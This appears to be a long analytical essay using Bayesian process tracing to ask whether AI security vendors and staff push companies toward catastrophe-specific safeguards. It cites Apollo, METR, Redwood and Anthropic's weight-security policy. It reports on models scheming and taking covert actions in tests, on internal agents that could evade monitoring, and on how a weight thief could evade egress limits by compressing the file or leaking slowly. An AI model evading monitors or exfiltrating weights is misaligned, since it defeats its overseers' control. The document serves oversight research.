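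| Explanation | Timing | Who proposes the measure | Cost | Which companies adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | After the security staff have gained standing, with no outside event needed | Staff who earned their standing through commercial security work | Above commercial need, but bearable | Those where such staff have a say |
| Ordinary business interest | When customers or valuable assets make it pay | Product and security managers doing their normal jobs | Below the expected benefit to the business | Those with similar customers and assets, whatever their staff believe |
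| Incidents | Within weeks or months of a failure, perhaps fading later | Senior managers and whoever handles the incident | High at first, and aimed at the latest failure | The affected company, then others that fear the same |
| Law and government pressure | Around deadlines, votes and official demands | Legal and policy staff | About what the authorities require | Nearly all those under the same pressure |
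| Leaders' prior beliefs | Early, often before the security staff had any standing | Founders and executives | Possibly high, with no commercial return | Those whose leaders had already voiced the worry |
| Direct advocacy | After a research result, a warning or a campaign | Outside researchers, or safety staff with no commercial record | Often above commercial need | Those whose decision-makers know or read the advocates |

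Conversion and direct advocacy are the hardest pair to separate, since they predict similar costs and timing. Telling them apart depends mostly on the history of the person who made the request. If a safety researcher with a strong publication record spends six months on product security and then persuades the board to adopt a safeguard, it is hard to know whether the publications or the security work swayed the board. The clearest cases would involve people whom the company knew only for their commercial work.

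An executive who worries about catastrophe is more likely both to hire worried security staff and to approve costly safeguards, so the two would appear together even if the staff had no influence. To test for this, an investigator could check what the company's leaders said and did before the staff arrived, and whether the staff ever got them to adopt a safeguard they had previously turned down.

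A measure's design can also suggest who pushed for it. Outsiders tend to push for measures they can verify, but employees, as Redwood Research points out, can check from inside whether the company keeps its word. An effective safeguard that is almost impossible to verify from outside is therefore more likely to come from insiders or leaders than from the law.

Several causes will often work together. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, observes that mutually exclusive explanations are exceedingly rare in social science. Suppose a security team asks for a hold on internal use in spring and the company refuses. In July there is a serious incident, like the ones at OpenAI in 2026, and within a week the company introduces the hold that the team had designed. Other companies alarmed by the same incident take six months to introduce one. The incident explains why the company became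 willing to adopt the hold, and the team's work may explain why it could do so within a week.

Fairfield and Charman handle mixed causes by splitting them into separate hypotheses, such as "the incident alone" and "mostly the incident, with some help from the staff". Conversion includes getting a measure adopted sooner, so the company in this example would be a partial case of it, but only if the team's standing made the difference. Managers in a crisis might have adopted any finished plan, whoever had written it.

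### Weighing the evidence with odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each piece of evidence on the odds that a claim is true:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. The claim here is that conversion happens at a particular company. All the figures are illustrative.

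Suppose the odds that conversion happens at a company start at 1:3, a probability of 25%. We then learn that the company requires two-party access to its model weights. The chance of finding this rule might be 0.9 if conversion happens there. It might still be 0.8 if conversion doesn't happen, because so many companies have business reasons for such a rule. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so the odds rise from 0.333 to 0.375 and the probability from 25% to 27%.

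A decision record that names a commercial security team as the cause of a catastrophe-specific measure would raise the probability far more. Perhaps there is a 0.2 chance of finding one if conversion happens and a 0.02 chance if it doesn't. The ratio is 10, so finding the record raises the odds to 3.33 to 1 and the probability from 25% to 77%. Failing to find it has a probability of 0.8 if conversion happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, a ratio of about 0.82, so the probability falls only to 21%. Bennett's own example of a smoking gun is similarly lopsided, with the probability starting at 40% and rising to 73% or falling to 36%.

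The table applies the same method to two more observations, again starting from 25%. The request is a hoop test, and its probabilities are the ones Befani uses for that kind of test.

| Observation | Chance if conversion happens | Chance if it doesn't | Probability if the observation holds | Probability if it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has two-party access | 0.9 | 0.8 | 27% | 14% |
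| Security staff asked for the measure before the decision | 0.95 | 0.5 | 39% | 3% |
| Somebody finds a record naming the security team | 0.2 | 0.02 | 77% | 21% |
| The company's complete file names the security team | 0.9 | 0.03 | 91% | 3% |

The absence of a two-party access rule is more informative than its presence. The rule is ordinary, so if a company's security staff have influence and still haven't obtained it, commercial security work is unlikely to lead that company to adopt safeguards against catastrophe.

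Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, as for sound. A likelihood ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30, which they regard as decisive. They also cite an estimate that people can't reliably distinguish degrees of belief less than about one decibel apart. Adopting two-party access provides half a decibel, so it is practically no evidence. About twenty independent observations of that strength would equal one decision record.

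Research on lobbying gives another reason not to infer influence from outcomes. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) reports a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities during the Covid-19 pandemic, in which larger organisations saw more of their political goals realised even when they lobbied little. A security team may likewise get what it wants because the company needed it anyway.

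Evidence that fits the claim can count against it. Suppose a company adopts a hold on internal use within a month of a public incident, and incidents are the only rival explanation. If this timing has a probability of 0.1 under conversion and 0.5 under the rival, the adoption lowers the probability of conversion from 25% to 6%.

Weak evidence can add up, however. Five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, would together raise a probability of 25% to 72%. But independent observations are hard to find. If three newspapers repeat the same employee's story, an investigator has roughly one piece of evidence. Companies also copy one another's safeguards, so the fifth adoption of a measure is much weaker evidence than the first.

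The starting probability of 25% is debatable. If conversion and its five rivals had equal shares, it would be 17%, and the decision record would then raise it to 67%. The result depends more on the 0.02 chance of finding such a record without conversion. A company might credit its security team out of courtesy, or because "our security experts recommended it" sounds better than "our lawyers insisted". If that chance is really 0.1, finding a record raises the probability from 25% to only 40%. Befani advises particular suspicion of low figures like 0.02 when they favour a theory that somebody wants to confirm, since people tend to forget the other ways the evidence could have arisen. A range of 40% to 77% is therefore a fairer summary than 77% alone.

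### Missing records and interested witnesses

Companies make most of these decisions in private. Dür warns that a researcher who insists on seeing every step of private lobbying will wrongly conclude that nobody had any influence. TASO's *Process tracing*, a guide from a British centre for research on higher education, distinguishes unavailable evidence from evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. Unavailable evidence limits how confident one can become in the explanation. So if nobody outside a company can find out who proposed a safeguard, the hoop test has produced no result. The drop to 3% in the table applies only when there is good evidence that the security staff did not ask.

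How much a missing record should count as evidence depends on whether the people involved had a reason to leave one. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte, 2021) recommends asking how those people decided whether to leave traces of their actions and motives, and whether the theory itself predicts silence. An AI company has good reasons to keep the details of its weight security secret, and its lawyers may not want a file showing that managers once refused a safeguard, so silence about those matters is normal. But a company that had introduced a costly hold on its own models would usually want regulators and recruits to know. If it publishes long reports about its safety work and never mentions a hold, it probably doesn't have one.

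Testimony fills some of the gaps, but the witnesses have interests too. Dür notes that lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while decision-makers like to insist that nobody influences them. Researchers who spent years on commercial security to gain influence have a reason to think it worked. Their managers may prefer to say that the company would have done the right thing anyway.

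Fairfield and Charman suggest treating the fact that a particular person made a statement as the evidence, then asking how likely that person would be to make it under each explanation. Suppose a security lead tells an interviewer that the team's reputation won the argument. If the lead would say this with probability 0.5 when it is true and 0.25 when it is false, hearing it raises the probability of conversion from 25% to 40%. The same statement would be stronger evidence if it came from a manager who had opposed the measure. An admission by the security lead that years of good relations had achieved nothing would also be stronger evidence, but against conversion.

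### Findings against the claim

Befani distinguishes evidence that investigators would love to see from evidence that they would hate not to see, and warns that people who favour a theory tend to look only for the first kind. Supporters of the influence claim could easily do this by studying only success stories. Four kinds of finding would weaken the claim.

It would undermine the claim if security staff gained influence but never pressed for a catastrophe-specific measure. They may be too busy with product work or no longer see the need. Since they can always say they are saving their credibility for later, an investigator should set a time limit in advance. Two years after they gain a real say in decisions seems generous, given how quickly AI is changing.

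Refused requests would be more damaging to the claim, especially when a company follows a team's advice on product security but rejects the same team's advice on internal use of its models. The team's standing on product security would clearly not have carried over to internal use. A single refusal is weak evidence, because the proposal may have been bad. Dür adds that a group which seems to have failed may have prevented something worse. For example, a security team that is refused a two-week hold might still have stopped managers from ending the monitoring of internal agents. It should get credit for this only if there is evidence that someone was proposing to end the monitoring, because otherwise any refusal could be excused in the same way.

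The claim would also be weaker if companies without such staff adopted the same measures equally fast. Suppose the chance of seeing equal speed is 0.3 if conversion happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. Seeing it would then lower the probability from 25% to about 12%. Outsiders can often observe how fast companies adopt measures, but the comparison requires similar companies. Wang discusses Runhardt's argument that evidence of causation should come from sufficiently similar cases that lack the supposed cause, and replies that such cases are hard to find. They are certainly hard to find among AI developers, because only a few are at the frontier and they differ in their leaders, customers and legal exposure as well as in their security staff.

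Finally, a company might drop its safeguards once they interfere with its business. If it lifts a hold on internal use the first time the hold threatens a launch, the hold reduced risk only while the company had little reason to remove it. The investigator has to check what replaced the hold, though, because a company may also abandon a clumsy control for a better one.

Supporters could answer any of these findings by narrowing the claim, for example by saying that influence works only at companies with sympathetic leaders, or only for measures that cause less than a week's delay. They may well be right, and a narrower claim could still justify some people's careers. But TASO's guide says that the more someone modifies a hypothesis, the more important it is to find and test new predictions from it, or the result will be a just-so story. If supporters narrow the claim to exclude one company's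 refusals, they need evidence from another company.

### When a company has adopted a measure

The test works only if investigators define adoption in advance. Dür notes that influence can operate during agenda setting, decision-making or implementation. A security team could get a safeguard onto the agenda and approved but fail to get it implemented. The adoption date is therefore the day the safeguard takes effect, even if the company announced it a year earlier.

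How to credit partial adoption depends on the measure. A company should get credit for two-party access or egress limits only when the measure covers every system that holds the weights of the model in question. If it covers the servers that customers use but not a research cluster with the same files, a thief will go to the research cluster. For monitoring, the investigator can credit the share of internal AI agents that the company covers, because watching 60% of them is much better than watching none. That share must include the most capable models, since monitoring them matters most.

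If a team asks for a two-week hold on internal use and gets one day, whether the request succeeded depends on what the company would have done without it. Dür criticises a case study of an oil shipping forum for using a stricter standard. The forum prevented a European compensation fund that it strongly opposed, yet the study judged it not particularly influential because its success concerned only technical questions. By the more sensible standard, a one-day hold is a small success if the company would otherwise have had none, but not if it had planned a one-day hold from the start.

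A written promise does not count as adoption, but if the security staff drafted it, it is evidence for an earlier link in the chain because it shows that they pressed for the measure. The investigator should treat a promise as a refused request if the company misses its deadline or quietly removes the promise from its safety framework before carrying it out. If the promise has no deadline, twelve months is a reasonable allowance for any measure that doesn't require new hardware.

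A safeguard counts as having survived once it has delayed a release, denied access to somebody senior or taken computing power from a team that wanted it, and has remained in force afterwards. Until then, the last step in the chain remains unproven, however long the policy has existed.

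## People and suppliers who moved from paid security work to safety decisions

The most direct way to apply this test is to follow particular people and firms along the five links and note where the public record ends. Few qualify, because they must have sold security, worried about catastrophe, and reached a position to influence an AI company's decisions.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's case is the easiest to trace because it publishes more about itself than the other candidates do. It launched in May 2023 and became known for testing AI models for scheming, which means pursuing their own goals while appearing to share their developer's goals. In 2026 it also began selling a safety product of the kind its chief executive, Hobbhahn, recommends.

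By then Apollo already had standing at OpenAI. In a survey of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, OpenAI named Apollo among the independent labs that had helped it check for key risks. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes joint research with Apollo on a training method that cut the rate of covert actions in tests of one model, o3, from 13% to 0.4%. Whatever influence Apollo had at OpenAI at the end of 2025 probably came from research like this.

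In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said demand for its research and testing was growing quickly and a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It set up a separate product team and raised money from investors, while philanthropists continued to pay for its governance work and some of its research. To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, who may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, took the seat. This gives some protection against the commercial drift that Hobbhahn worries about, though the other two directors could presumably outvote Kokotajlo.

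The product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write software. Apollo had a working prototype in January, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026), and launched Watcher in February with Tailscale, whose software collects the logs of all the agents in an organisation. Watcher looks for more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception, ignored instructions and dangerous code, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that by May Watcher could also block an agent's action or redirect the agent.

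Apollo planned to start with companies at the frontier of building or using agents, and to adapt its tools for a broader market later. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* describes Watcher's customers only as "agent-building scale-ups and multinational enterprises". That sounds more like the ordinary business market that Hobbhahn feared a safety company might drift into than the handful of companies that train the most capable models. But Apollo says in a recruiting post that Watcher is also meant to catch agents that deceive people or undermine oversight, so these customers may be paying for some protection that matters for catastrophe too.

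No public account shows an AI company adopting an internal safeguard because of Watcher. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the closest case, a trial project at Anthropic. Auto mode decides whether Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, may take its next action. Apollo tested it, recommended improvements, and reports that Anthropic implemented them.

An outside organisation therefore got an AI company to improve a monitor. But auto mode is a customer product, so Anthropic had commercial reasons to fix it. Apollo says the project built on its years of testing models before release, and Watcher was only five months old. A company also does not need much respect for a tester to fix a fault the tester has just demonstrated. Apollo is the only source for the result, although Anthropic could easily have contradicted a false account.

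A second project, at OpenAI in September, came closer to an internal safeguard. Apollo tested Auto-review, which reviews requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its restricted environment, so that the user doesn't have to. In October the two organisations were still working on the weaknesses Apollo had found. OpenAI both sells Auto-review and uses it internally, so repairs to the product should also improve the company's control of its own agents. That would count as transfer, because the safeguard would improve without anyone having to persuade OpenAI to care more about catastrophe.

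The effect on safety is also hard to judge. With Auto-review, Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and OpenAI says the tool makes the company more confident about running long tasks without a person watching. A better monitor may lead OpenAI to give its agents more freedom, which is roughly Wei Dai's worry about solving problems that companies already recognise.

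In late September 2026, Apollo Research also argued that outside evaluators need the same access as employees, because tests of finished models could not have caught incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Hobbhahn made related arguments to the US Senate. Few customers ask for such access. A company that grants it has to show outsiders some of its most valuable secrets, so it seems fair to count this as a catastrophe-specific measure, although it is not one of the safeguards most at issue.

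Seven weeks later, OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo work inside the company for four months, according to the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The Apollo team will publish two reports on, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI during internal use.

Apollo got much less access than an employee has. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property, and that it selects the staff Apollo may interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to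 other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo asked for access and soon received some, which might count as a partial success, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access on 12 September, more than two weeks before Apollo published its argument. He was responding to a similar pledge by Anthropic, and both pledges followed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These events explain fairly well why OpenAI wanted outside assessors. Apollo's reputation may explain why OpenAI chose it as one of them, but Apollo had earned most of that reputation before it had anything to sell.

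### Irregular

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is more of a security company than Apollo is. It evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, builds security products, and has published work on protecting model weights. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI named Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo as outside labs that helped check its models.

This shows that Irregular had a working relationship with OpenAI, which may well have given Irregular some standing. The relationship doesn't show that Irregular asked OpenAI for a safeguard or that OpenAI adopted one as a result. Publishing advice on weight security isn't enough to show influence either, since a company that follows the advice may already have been planning the same controls.

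The lack of a documented adoption is only weak evidence against the claim here, because a supplier that persuaded a company to change how it protects its model weights might be unable to tell anyone. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract under which an evaluation firm needs the AI company's consent to publish confidential information. One company that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey would not name the outside organisations it used.

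Suppliers can also change safeguards without having much influence. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two outside testing partners had found its models reaching the public internet during cybersecurity tests, and said that standards for test environments needed to evolve. If companies now isolate their tests better, they may be doing so because of the failures themselves.

### Zico Kolter and OpenAI's safety committee

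Zico Kolter has far more formal power than either supplier. According to his website, he heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and is co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, an AI security company. If Gray Swan's commercial work helped him get the OpenAI position, his case would come closer to conversion than any other.

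The committee had four members when Kolter spoke to the Associated Press (Fortune, 2025). It belongs to the non-profit that oversees OpenAI and can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that scrutinises the company's restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this arrangement a condition of letting OpenAI restructure in 2025.

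Kolter described how the committee used these powers when he testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

A delayed release costs money, so this is better evidence than a written policy. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns range from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. A delay to fix a mental health problem could be valuable without being aimed specifically at catastrophe. The lack of pushback might mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to bother them. A committee chair testifying in a case about the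 organisation's conduct also has some reason to describe the committee as effective.

The committee's influence inside the company is even less clear. Kolter described delays to releases, but the safeguards most at issue apply earlier, when only staff and internal systems can use a model. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit has any staff dedicated to this oversight, and the committee's members work part-time. It is also unclear whether anyone told them about the failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

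Commercial work could matter mainly by helping Kolter get his seat on the committee, because a committee with a legal right to stop a release doesn't need to persuade anybody. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024. The Bradford Era (2024) reported that he had become head of Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department that June and had been at the university since 2012. He was then technical adviser to Gray Swan, which the newspaper described as a Pittsburgh start-up.

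Kolter's academic career seems enough to explain his appointment. OpenAI might easily have chosen a department head who studied the security of AI models and had never founded a company, but it seems much less likely to have chosen the founder of a young security company who had no such academic record. His academic and commercial work can't be separated completely, because his research and Gray Swan's business concern similar problems, and practical experience may have made him a more attractive candidate. But the appointment would be nearly as likely if the commercial work had played no part, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the appointment hardly supports the claim.

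Others have reached similar positions without selling security. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the same committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that AI would soon escape human control with catastrophic results, and said the industry was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Evidently, at least after the summer's incidents, OpenAI did not require someone to earn trust on smaller problems before expressing such views.

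Two people who have led OpenAI's Preparedness team, which deals with severe risks, had careers that did not depend on commercial security work, as Mint's *'Things to move fast'* describes them. Aleksander Madry came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, and OpenAI later moved him to work on AI reasoning. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic's technical staff in February 2026 and had earlier been a product manager at Google DeepMind. Madry's reassignment also shows that a company can take back the authority it gives to an employee. It is harder to take authority back from a committee whose powers rest on an agreement with two states.

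### Access without selling security

The clearest case of outsiders improving an internal safeguard involves two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitored its internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

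OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring during the exercise, so the two organisations shouldn't get credit for the whole expansion. They have a strong claim to credit for the particular repairs because they told OpenAI about the weaknesses, though OpenAI might have found the same ones later.

METR's access doesn't seem to depend on commercial work. It says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, though it gets free use of their products. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes METR acknowledging that this free use and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies. So METR faces some of the same pressure as a supplier, but it earned its position through research.

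OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 allow a rough comparison between organisations that sell products and those that don't. Apollo sells Watcher, and Goodfire sells tools for studying what happens inside a model. METR and Transluce, which studies AI systems and their evaluation, are non-profits. If selling to the industry earned extra trust, Apollo and Goodfire might have obtained better terms.

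Commercial standing may have mattered slightly. Apollo has four months, Transluce has six weeks for its first assessment, and METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, which is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire says it has deep access to OpenAI's models and systems. But the four organisations do different jobs. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Even if the pattern is 1.2 times as likely when commercial standing matters as when it doesn't, which seems generous, it would raise a 25% probability of conversion only to 29%.

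Anthropic's choice of evaluator is better evidence that business relationships can bring access. In September 2026 it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies had been running a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The partnership may have helped Accenture get the job. However, the partnership's purpose was to get businesses to use Anthropic's tools, and there is no sign that Accenture had used it to press for protection against catastrophe.

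The appointment also revealed a drawback of commercial work that is mostly missing from the theoretical arguments. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. If companies or governments adopt this rule, a firm with large security sales to an AI company will be unable to inspect it. Apollo could soon have to choose between selling to a company and inspecting it. A large contract to supply Watcher to OpenAI would bring Apollo closer to the company, but it would also give outsiders a good reason to distrust Apollo's reports on it.

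Some evidence suggests that evaluators earn trust by doing careful safety work, and that this record gives them more freedom than a new commercial relationship does. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them.

### Refusals that nobody announces

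People tend to publish their successes. Apollo reported that Anthropic had followed its recommendations on auto mode. If Anthropic had ignored them, Apollo might have published only the general lessons, since it hoped to run more such projects with AI companies. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies provide access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

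The resulting bias can be large. Suppose twenty suppliers each ask an AI company for a costly safeguard, and the companies grant four requests and refuse sixteen. If three of the successes but only one of the refusals become public, an outsider will see a 75% success rate when the real rate is 20%. Correcting this would require a list of everyone who asked, because collecting more success stories wouldn't remove the bias.

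Nobody outside the companies has such a list, and outsiders often can't check the successes either. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose contributors include people at METR, Apollo and many universities, concluded in January 2026 that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate. As part of the summer exercise, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

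Refusals sometimes become public when someone leaves a company. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI, described seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised much more. Fired employees may be unusually critical of their employer, but they also have less reason to protect its reputation, and the published terms are consistent with Balesni's account.

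Disclosure rules can also reveal refusals, because an organisation that has agreed to describe its working conditions must do so even when they are bad. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology, follows a voluntary standard of this kind. It disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five working days with the Astra model before release but gave it four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. NPR found that such short periods were common, and Daniel Kokotajlo told its reporters that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

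These examples concern access. Refusals of actual safeguards are probably harder to find, because a security engineer who revealed that managers had refused to restrict access to the weights would also reveal a weakness that thieves could exploit. An evaluator can complain about having too little time without giving away a secret.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI should reduce the bias a little. Apollo can publish something it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or there is independent proof. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo's two reports could therefore provide evidence about both successful and unsuccessful requests.

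### The cases against the five links

In the table below, "documented" means that a participant or news organisation has publicly described the link. "Plausible" means that the circumstances are consistent with a link but nobody has shown that it existed, and "no public evidence" means that none of the accounts above supports it.

A few entries depend on judgement. Apollo's possible success is its limited access to OpenAI as an embedded assessor, which has several competing explanations. Kolter's possible successes are the two delays, which may or may not have concerned catastrophic risks. The entry for METR and Redwood counts OpenAI's repairs to its internal monitoring as adoption, relying on OpenAI's own account. The METR and Redwood row and the Christiano row are comparisons that show what people achieved without commercial security work.

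| Case | Did commercial security work | Gained standing from it | Pressed for a catastrophe-specific measure | Company adopted it because of them | Measure survived when costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Documented | Plausible | Documented | Plausible | No public evidence |
| Irregular | Documented | Plausible | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Zico Kolter | Documented | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | No public evidence |
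| METR and Redwood Research | No public evidence | No public evidence | Documented | Documented | No public evidence |
| Paul Christiano | No public evidence | No public evidence | Plausible | No public evidence | No public evidence |

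## Anthropic's controls on access to model weights

Anthropic has written about access to its model weights since July 2023, so outsiders can follow its two-party rule from recommendation to use. Because the rule is ordinary, its adoption is not much evidence that commercial security work leads companies to adopt safeguards against catastrophe. Anthropic's decisions to add less ordinary controls and to weaken some of its promises are more informative.

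### From recommendation to use

In July 2023, Anthropic called two-party control "necessary" for securing advanced AI and said it was already implementing the practice. It wanted two-party control to cover every system used to develop, train, host or run a frontier model.

Anthropic argued that future models could upend national security and needed far more protection than other commercial technology. But the first tool it recommended was a conventional one that it said was familiar from drug manufacturing, food safety and finance. It also suggested that governments make such security practices a condition of their contracts with AI companies. Anthropic was already adopting these practices, so the requirement would have added little to its work.

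The first Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September 2023. It set out specific safeguards for more dangerous models, but in October 2024 Anthropic replaced many of them with general standards that left it free to choose the methods. Anthropic's record of updates to the policy (2026) includes a list of planned controls, also from October 2024, which the company called non-binding. They included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights, planting fake weights to lure intruders, and regularly searching its offices for hidden devices. Many of the controls were already in place, but Anthropic didn't say which.

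In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not established that it was. The security protections consisted of more than 100 new controls, including the two-party rule. The rule was therefore in use no later than 22 months after Anthropic said it was implementing it.

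It is harder to tell how complete the controls were. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Some exceptions are normal in any large security programme, but an exception to a two-party rule may let a thief reach the weights without a second person's approval.

### How an egress limit works

A model's answers are mostly text, which takes up far less space than its weights. A company can therefore limit the rate of outgoing data so that copying the weights is slow but customers never notice the limit. Anthropic considered this control more specific to protecting weights than the two-party rule was.

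The figures in this example are assumed. A model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Its customers receive a million tokens a second at 4 bytes each, or 4 megabytes a second. The company caps outgoing data at 10 megabytes a second, which leaves 6 for a thief who has broken in. Copying the weights at that rate takes about 333,000 seconds, or nearly four days. If the security team blocks the transfer after 24 hours, the thief has about a quarter of the file, which is probably of little use.

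But the thief might first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality. Copying them would then take about 23 hours, slightly less than the security team needs to react. The thief might instead copy the uncompressed file at only 1 megabyte a second, hoping that nobody notices such a small flow, and finish after 23 days. The spare capacity must therefore be smaller than the size of the file divided by the time the team needs to react. This limit is 5.8 megabytes a second for the compressed file, and much lower if a slow leak could go unnoticed for a week.

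Anthropic called its limits of May 2025 preliminary and expected to eventually reach rates low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. The work had already required Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, a benefit any company would value. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation for keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, which would be much more disruptive.

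A cap on network traffic does not stop someone who can carry a disk out of the building, so protection against theft also depends on which insiders the company tries to guard against.

### Which insiders the standard covers

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, shortly before activating it. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded every insider who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. After the change, the standard apparently no longer required protection against an engineer with such access who planned to sell the weights to a criminal gang.

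The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. ASL-3 was mainly about chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic thought the danger there came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, were more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought the employees able to steal the weights were too few to affect the risk much. A model's ability to do AI research could also trigger the standard, but there Anthropic worried mostly about sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally requires no theft.

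The argument about numbers isn't fully convincing. If one employee posted the weights online, anyone with the right hardware could run the model without safeguards, so the number of possible thieves matters less than what happens after a single theft. Anthropic may have thought such a leak very unlikely, and a motive for posting the weights is harder to imagine than one for secretly selling them.

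The exclusion is also odd given the two-party rule, which largely defends against people with legitimate access. Anthropic kept the rule but stopped promising that its security would be good enough against those people. Perhaps it could not meet the broader standard in time, or its security staff may have recommended the change because they knew the controls' limits. Neither explanation suggests much pressure from an influential security team for protection beyond commercial need.

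The definition of an insider later caused a public dispute about people who don't work for Anthropic. The company runs its models on computers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these include any such teams at the three cloud companies. If so, Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against the companies whose computers hold its weights.

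Someone at Anthropic replied that this threat was out of scope and that the 14 May change made this clear. The critic disagreed, saying that everyone they had talked to about the policy took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. The critic also thought the company's reading had strange consequences. If the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind were insiders with authorised access, one of them downloading Claude's weights to a personal computer would apparently not be a security incident.

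The critic accepted that someone might have authorised access in one sense and still commit a breach, for example by working on the weights without extensive logging. But the critic still counted hundreds of people with both the opportunity and a motive to obtain the weights, many of them outside Anthropic.

The wording slightly favours Anthropic, because the definition depends on access to systems and not on a person's employer. The critic is more persuasive about what a reader would expect, since a promise to resist corporate espionage is worth much less if it leaves out the three companies best placed to commit it.

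Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and approval for access to the models they run. Some form of the two-party rule may therefore apply in the partners' data centres too. But outsiders can't check whether the rule covers every system that holds the weights, so Anthropic should not be credited with full adoption.

### Security goals that became recommendations

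Version 2.2 of the policy required protection against theft by foreign states for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI development. Its rules for ASL-3 went as far as pausing training or deleting a model's weights if the company could not secure them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with Version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by states is now in the second group.

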